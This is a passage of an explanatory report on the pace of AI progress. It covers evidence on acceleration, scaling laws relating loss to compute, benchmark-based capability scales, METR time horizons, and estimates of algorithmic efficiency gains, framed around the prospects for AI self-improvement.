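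Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a field that already moves fast. In a discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant considered a secret trillion-dollar AI project, which would have cost about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time. At the rate training runs were then growing, the project would have been less than four years ahead, which AI Impacts would not count as even a small discontinuity.

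### Has AI progress accelerated?

A jump and an acceleration have different consequences. Suppose the best AI models gain 10 points a year on some scale. A one-off jump of 10 extra points puts them a year ahead of the old trend, and they stay a year ahead if the old rate then resumes. If progress instead accelerates to 20 points a year, they are one year ahead after a year and five years ahead after five.

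Large jumps ahead of trend and increases in the rate of progress have each occurred without the other. After the burst of pyramid building that began with Djoser, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164, yet no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history.

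Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggested that a jump may signal further fast progress, but called this a quick observation that needed checking. The method probably accounts for part of the pattern, because AI Impacts generally started a new, faster trend only at its third point. It therefore measured the first points of any acceleration against the old, slower rate, which makes them look like jumps.

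For recent AI, the evidence favours acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of results on mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

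For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier part of the record and compared how well they predicted the performance of models from the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line, meaning progress at a constant rate, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth.

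On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Two lines gave the best predictions overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast, so this account includes both a jump and an acceleration.

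AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would be little use for judging that jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index goes back only to March 2022, and the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. To be ten years ahead of trend, they would have needed a single gain about four times as large as the total gain recorded before them.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its results best. It gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Progress may not have sped up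 as much on tasks without checkable answers.

Epoch AI's measures track what models can do but not the effort that went into them, so they cannot show whether AI's own contribution to research caused the acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, and these changes may be enough to explain it.

The data also leave open whether the acceleration is over. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted new models nearly as well as the two straight lines did. If the two lines are right, reasoning models raised the pace once and it has been steady since, but if one of the curves is right, the pace is still rising.

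## What does more computing power buy?

Engineers have measured the return on computing power, one of the main inputs to AI development. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so engineers first train many small models and use the results to predict how the large one will perform. The formulas they fit to those results are called scaling laws. Because the training method stays roughly the same while the scale changes, a scaling law measures one of the returns Yudkowsky asked about, the return on extra hardware for a fixed algorithm.

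### Error and the amount of data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied four fields of machine learning. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the fewest errors on examples not used in training. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time across many graphics processors.

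In every field, error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and b sets how steeply error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 220 times |
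| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Theory had mostly predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice as much data. The figures for text are long extrapolations, because the training sets varied in size by a factor of only a few hundred. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually at an error that no amount of data can remove, although they had not reached that point in any real application.

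Better model designs lowered the curves but did not make them steeper. In character prediction, for example, a different training algorithm cut the error by about 5 per cent at every scale. Because the curve is so flat, achieving the same gain with more data would have taken about 70 per cent more of it. Small improvements in method are therefore valuable when returns to scale are slow.

### Error and computing power

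Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work from data to computing power in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the models' shape and the length of text the models could take in. They measured error by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero.

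They fitted one power law for each resource, assuming the other resources were plentiful:

- **Model size:** loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters.
- **Data:** loss is proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens.
- **Computing power:** loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is the training compute, divided in the best way between model size and data.

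According to the third formula, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model's shape hardly mattered, since changing its ratio of width to depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly.

They also calculated that developers with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers followed this advice. By early 2022, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion, both on about 300 billion tokens.

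### Why the next study disagreed

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found at DeepMind that these models were much too large for the amount of text they had learned from. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss for each amount of computation.
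2. They fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The loss was high for very small and very large models and lowest at a size in between.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. These two terms make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model must train on less text.

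All three methods implied that developers should increase model size and data about equally, so with ten times the computation, each should grow by a little over three times. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was more than 7 points higher.

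They traced the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each step of training changes the model. Engineers usually lower it gradually, and the loss is lowest once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. Short training runs therefore looked less effective than they would have been with a schedule of the right length, which biased the results towards large models with little training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives much the same diagnosis. Kaplan and colleagues had also used smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relationship between computing power and the best model size is slightly different for small models than for large ones.

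Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations using the same amount of computing power. Their model of 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than one of 4.74 billion, which was close to the size Kaplan's formula recommended.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher almost entirely because its developers divided the same amount of computing power better between model size and training data. The earlier scaling curve therefore partly reflected how inefficiently developers had been using their hardware.

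### A corrected formula and a worked example

The third method had a separate error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. The formula's published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

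One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse still. The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
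|---|---|---|
| E, the irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α, for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β, for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Computation needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

The last row follows from the exponents. With the corrected values:

1. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.513, and the best amount of data as C^0.487.
2. The size term, A/N^α, therefore falls as C^(−0.348 × 0.513), or C^(−0.178). The data term falls at the same rate.
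3. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, a fall of about a third. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.178) times the computation, which is about 49.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the computation would cut the reducible part to 0.104 and the total by less than 3 per cent, to 1.921. The total could not halve, because the formula has a floor of 1.82. Kaplan's formula has no floor, which is one reason its millionfold figure is not comparable with the 49-fold one.

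### Is this the intelligence fizzle?

The fizzle argument of 2013 was that exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, which would mean the same improvement from every tenfold increase. Measured by loss, the returns are even worse. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035, and no amount of additional computing power can lower it by more than 0.157 in total.

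However, a small change in loss can greatly change the probability a model gives to a longer piece of text, because loss is an average over single tokens and the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A model whose loss is 0.053 lower gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about 200 times as much probability. The same improvement can therefore look negligible or enormous depending on whether it is measured per token or per passage, and the factor of 200 does not show that the better model is 200 times as useful.

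Yudkowsky wrote that in the fizzle scenario, faster chips would accomplish so little more than the previous generation that Intel would have no reason to build new factories. But the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Developers have evidently thought the returns worth an exponentially growing cost. They could be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

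### Combining benchmarks into one scale

To find out what a reduction in loss is worth, researchers need a measure of what models can do. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent models score near 100 per cent on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work.

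They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α (unrelated to the α in the loss formula), and assumed that:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI publishes the index in rescaled units. The method can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that share tests with both.

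On the original scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in 2025. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even though the calculation used no information about computing power.

That line mixes two causes, because newer models usually have both more computation and better methods. To isolate computation, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Each generation had four models of different sizes, trained with the same method. On average, ten times the computation raised capability by 0.39. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods would have taken about 500 times the computation. The slope differed considerably between generations, though, so the estimate ranges from about 190 times with the steepest slope to about 6,300 times with the shallowest.

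The line is also straight partly because of the choice of scale. With an S-shaped curve of this kind, each equal step in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. On a benchmark with a slope of one, a rise of 0.39 in capability takes a model's score from 50 to 60 per cent.

A single number also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning, and are often unrealistic.

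### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, not how long the AI itself works.

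*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a figure of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that prediction was much too low. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks, few of the tasks were very long, and for the long ones METR had often estimated how long a human would take.

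In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the full title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful.

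The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the calculation included people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

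AI time horizons can double at a steady rate while ability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came from progress through this easier range.

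### What ten times the computation buys

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scale with METR's time horizons. Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long, and the relationship explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Combining this with the LLaMA results gives a rough estimate of how task length increases with computing power.

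| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute |
|---|---|
| Total loss, starting from Chinchilla | Falls by less than 3% |
| Reducible loss | Falls by about a third |
| Capability on Ho's scale | Rises by 0.39, over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Time horizon | About 4 times as long |

The last row is the least certain, because the three LLaMA generations give figures ranging from about 3 to 5.5 times, and the link between capability and time horizon comes from comparing models that also differed in their training methods. Still, by this estimate doubling the time horizon takes only about three times the computation, while halving the reducible loss takes 49 times.

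So the same increase in hardware gives sharply diminishing returns in one unit and fairly good returns in another. For self-improvement, the useful unit is the amount of AI research a model can contribute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the published ECI. This return is logarithmic, as in the fizzle argument, but a fizzle does not necessarily follow, because each point might add a little or a lot to research. They calculate that progress would accelerate without outside help once each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent, assuming that returns to research effort (r) are 1 and that more efficient algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in computation. Using different units for the index would not change this result, because the required gain per unit would change to match.

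### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used for each. The charts did not show how much computation was used, so outsiders could not work out the returns.

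Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", and that even basic figures on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Commercial secrecy is one obstacle, but these returns are also harder to express as a general law. Developers can measure text-prediction error at every token of almost any text, whereas the result of reinforcement learning depends on which tasks they chose, how they rewarded success and how able the model already was. A success rate also cannot rise above 100 per cent. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, a part of AI research that self-improvement would have to cover.

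The recent pace may also depend on how little developers first spent on reinforcement learning. A developer can multiply a small part of its budget by ten quite cheaply, but not a large part. A 2026 forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

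Computation at the time of use also makes the older curves harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues caution that benchmark scores often depend heavily on how much of this computation a model gets, and their list includes some models only at a high reasoning setting. On a chart of capability against training compute, gains that partly came from longer reasoning then look like gains from training. Developers also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run.

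## How fast has machine-learning software become more efficient?

Researchers measure software progress by fixing what a model can do and estimating how much less computation a newer method needs to get there, whereas scaling laws hold the training method fixed and vary the computation. Estimates of the saving range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, and the forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is right. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research many times with different values for each unknown. A software intelligence explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

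### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which computation would have to increase, without the method, to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained the old way scores 50 per cent on a test with 100 units of computation and would need 400 units to score 60 per cent. If a new method reaches 60 per cent with 100 units, its compute-equivalent gain is 4, and those 100 units count as 400 units of effective compute.

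Researchers report the rate of improvement either as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the time it takes for the required computation to fall by half. Halving every 12 months is a twofold gain a year, halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain, and halving every 6 months is a fourfold gain. Using a single rate assumes that a method saves the same proportion of computation in small models as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this assumption.

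### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

The most direct way to measure efficiency gains is to train newer designs until they match an old result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, as the target. Their version of AlexNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 79.1 per cent of images. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the arithmetic operations each used to reach that accuracy.

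The number of operations needed to train a network depends on how many passes it makes through the training images and how many operations each pass takes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less computation. The computation needed therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

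Hernandez and Brown gave no uncertainty interval, but they showed how much the result depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. The gain also depends on the task. In translation from English to French, a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation, a gain of nearly fourfold a year.

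### Fitting one equation to many models

The choice of target is a more serious problem. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so newer methods seem to save little. Old methods may never reach a hard target, however much computation they use, which makes the saving look enormous. In their fitted model, the computation needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88 per cent halves in less than one month.

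They therefore used results as originally published, starting from a collection of 124 image classifiers and extending it. They modelled accuracy as σ(C) × σ(D), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. The formula for C was:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(computation)

The formula has separate terms for algorithms and scale. Each year adds 0.159 to C, whatever the size of the model. Doubling the computation adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. One year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings of computation, so the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is a 2.5-fold improvement per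 year, with a range from 1.4-fold to about tenfold. They found no clear improvement in how well algorithms used a given amount of data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. They gathered results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 had the necessary details. The measure was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to the loss and let both parameters and data become more valuable over time:

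L = E + A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are still the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The new symbols are t, the number of years since a reference date, and a and b, the yearly rates at which better algorithms make each parameter and each token, respectively, more effective. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year determines α and β, which describe the effect of scale, while comparing models of the same size from different years determines a and b.

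Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so their growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually summarised as eight months, which means efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their equation, and the ten best together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. They also used the equation to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The gain was about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

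### How the credit divides between algorithms and scale

Software improved quickly, but developers were also buying far more computation, so software did not necessarily produce most of the overall improvement. Both papers divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. As in the SAT contest between old and new solvers, software's share depends on whether we upgrade the software or the hardware first. The Shapley value averages over every possible order, which in that contest gives software and hardware 55.5 problems each.

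Algorithms accounted for between 25 and 70 per cent of the improvement in image classifiers, depending on which two models Erdil and Besiroglu compared. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises the split as roughly 45 per cent computation, 45 per cent algorithms and 10 per cent data. For language models, algorithms accounted for only about 5 to 40 per cent. Their share fell from 41 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 5 per cent of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 in 2019.

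Ho and colleagues found no sign that progress in algorithms had slowed, and thought it more likely that spending on computation had grown faster. Extending their rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while computation grew about a millionfold. They were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

### Are some developers better than others?

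The equation for language models assumes that all models released at the same time have the same software quality, although some developers clearly have better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

If developers with better algorithms use less data because they can compete without it, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the equation attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The error is reversed if the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 93 per cent in a case of the first kind and 16.5 per cent in a case of the second.

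In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. An exponent nine times too small makes progress in using data look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole rate, the computation needed for a given level of performance would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

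Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated a separate level of efficiency for each large developer and attributed the remaining variation to individual models. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a later version of the MMLU exam. The most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its computation as small developers did. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

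After accounting for developers, the study still found a 7.5-fold gain shared across the field. That is about 3.4-fold a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods, which makes a halving time of six years look far too long. Accounting for developers doesn't remove the bias completely, however, because a company also chooses how much computation to give each of its models.

### Estimates for recent models

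The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from later training and stops before the first reasoning models. To measure more recent progress, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale from their 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that:

capability = k × log(computation) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with computation, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate uses the average k from the three LLaMA generations, 0.168 in natural logarithms, to calculate b for other models. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

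That figure depends on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two generations of LLaMA imply gains of about 5 and 4 a year, but the third implies 20. Across all three, the range is 1 to 50. If we follow the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled (trained on a larger model's outputs), because the total does not include the larger model's computation.

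The gain from reasoning models is large enough to measure by itself. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor:

1. They fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute.
2. They read off how much computation the curve requires for a score as high as o1's.
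3. They divided this by the computation used for GPT-4o.

The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A similar comparison between two of Anthropic's Claude models gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, centred on 10-fold. At the older rate of 2.8-fold a year, a tenfold gain would have taken a little over two years.

However, only part of this gain is a saving. Ho and Berg separated the effects of new training and longer thinking by using a Claude model that can answer with or without extended thinking. Each accounted for about half of the gain (roughly threefold, since the two parts multiply). Thinking made the model's answers 10 to 20 times as long, so that half of the gain requires more computation every time the model is used. The gain also varied by task. For one version of the model, it was four times as large on a mathematics contest as on the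 science questions, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed no improvement from reasoning.

### Sixteen to sixty times a year?

Aaron Scher gives the highest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly others can match an existing capability with less computation. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he combined capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model.

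The estimated computation needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year on the median line. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted more falls 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. But the individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated computation. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not become ten times better in that week.

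One commenter argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have used computation wastefully. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, so the commenter withdrew the objection. But newer models may do well partly because developers tuned them to the benchmarks, and the analysis uses reasoning models' scores at their highest setting without counting the extra computation they use to answer.

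Scher and the commenter disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Scher predicted that by September 2026, a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was released, matching it would take a twentieth of the computation, while the commenter predicted about a thirteenth. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the summary on its governance site, gives the same figures.

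In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the literature for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the efficiency of all training, including the stages after pre-training, rose about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He reached this estimate by judgement rather than calculation, called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said that his numbers might change from day to day.

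| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers since 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all language-model developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.4 | Not given |
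| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier language models, many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around his overall estimate of 20 |
| Ho, 2026 | All training of language models | 10 | 2–50 |

Even the narrower intervals may be too narrow. Two years later, Epoch AI listed the 2024 estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. The seven estimates in the table are also not independent, because Ho worked on three of them and others rely on Epoch AI's data.

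### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of threefold and tenfold a year differ partly because the lower one covers only pre-training, while the higher one covers the whole training process. Anthropic once gave an informal, unexplained figure of threefold a year for improvements after pre-training. Multiplying that by the threefold gain from pre-training gives ninefold, close to Ho's guess for the whole process. The reasoning-model result also suggests that a pre-training figure leaves out a lot of the progress, but that result comes from a single step, which may not recur every year.

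The difference between frontier progress and catching up matters more for self-improvement. A follower can distil a leading model, copy proven methods, and train a small model to do what once required a huge one. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less computation but does not raise what the largest training run can achieve. An AI trying to become more capable than any existing system would therefore benefit from software progress only at the frontier rate, which Scher explicitly says he did not measure.

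The MMLU-Pro data contain both kinds of progress. The gain shared across the field was 7.5-fold, but the least computation any major developer needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. These two larger figures follow the most efficient model at each date, so they include the effects of unusually good developers, specialised models and any errors in the computation estimates. The computation used for the best-performing model grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to computation.

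The choice of benchmark can also raise the estimates. The index Scher used includes tasks that require using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models score badly on these tasks, so they seem to need far more computation than they would on tests from their own time. Predicting ordinary text is a more consistent measure over time, but it misses most of what reasoning models do better.

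Missing data make it hard to tell these explanations apart. Few figures for training compute are published, so the recent estimates rely on models whose compute outsiders can reasonably guess. For instance, Scher had no usable figure for o1, which would otherwise have counted as the first model at Grok 3's level. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, including it would make the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

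Forecasters use different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a twofold to sixfold efficiency gain a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold, and a 60-fold yearly gain compounds to 216,000-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. With training compute growing fourfold a year, Ho's tenfold yearly gain from software would make effective compute grow fortyfold a year.

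All these rates describe training efficiency, but the Jones equation needs running efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated running efficiency from the prices of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, the paper found a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the eight-month halving time for pre-training and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three rates are close, but a method can reduce the computation needed to train a model without reducing the computation needed to run it. Reasoning models, for example, need less training for a given score but much more computation for each answer.

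## Where do the efficiency gains come from?

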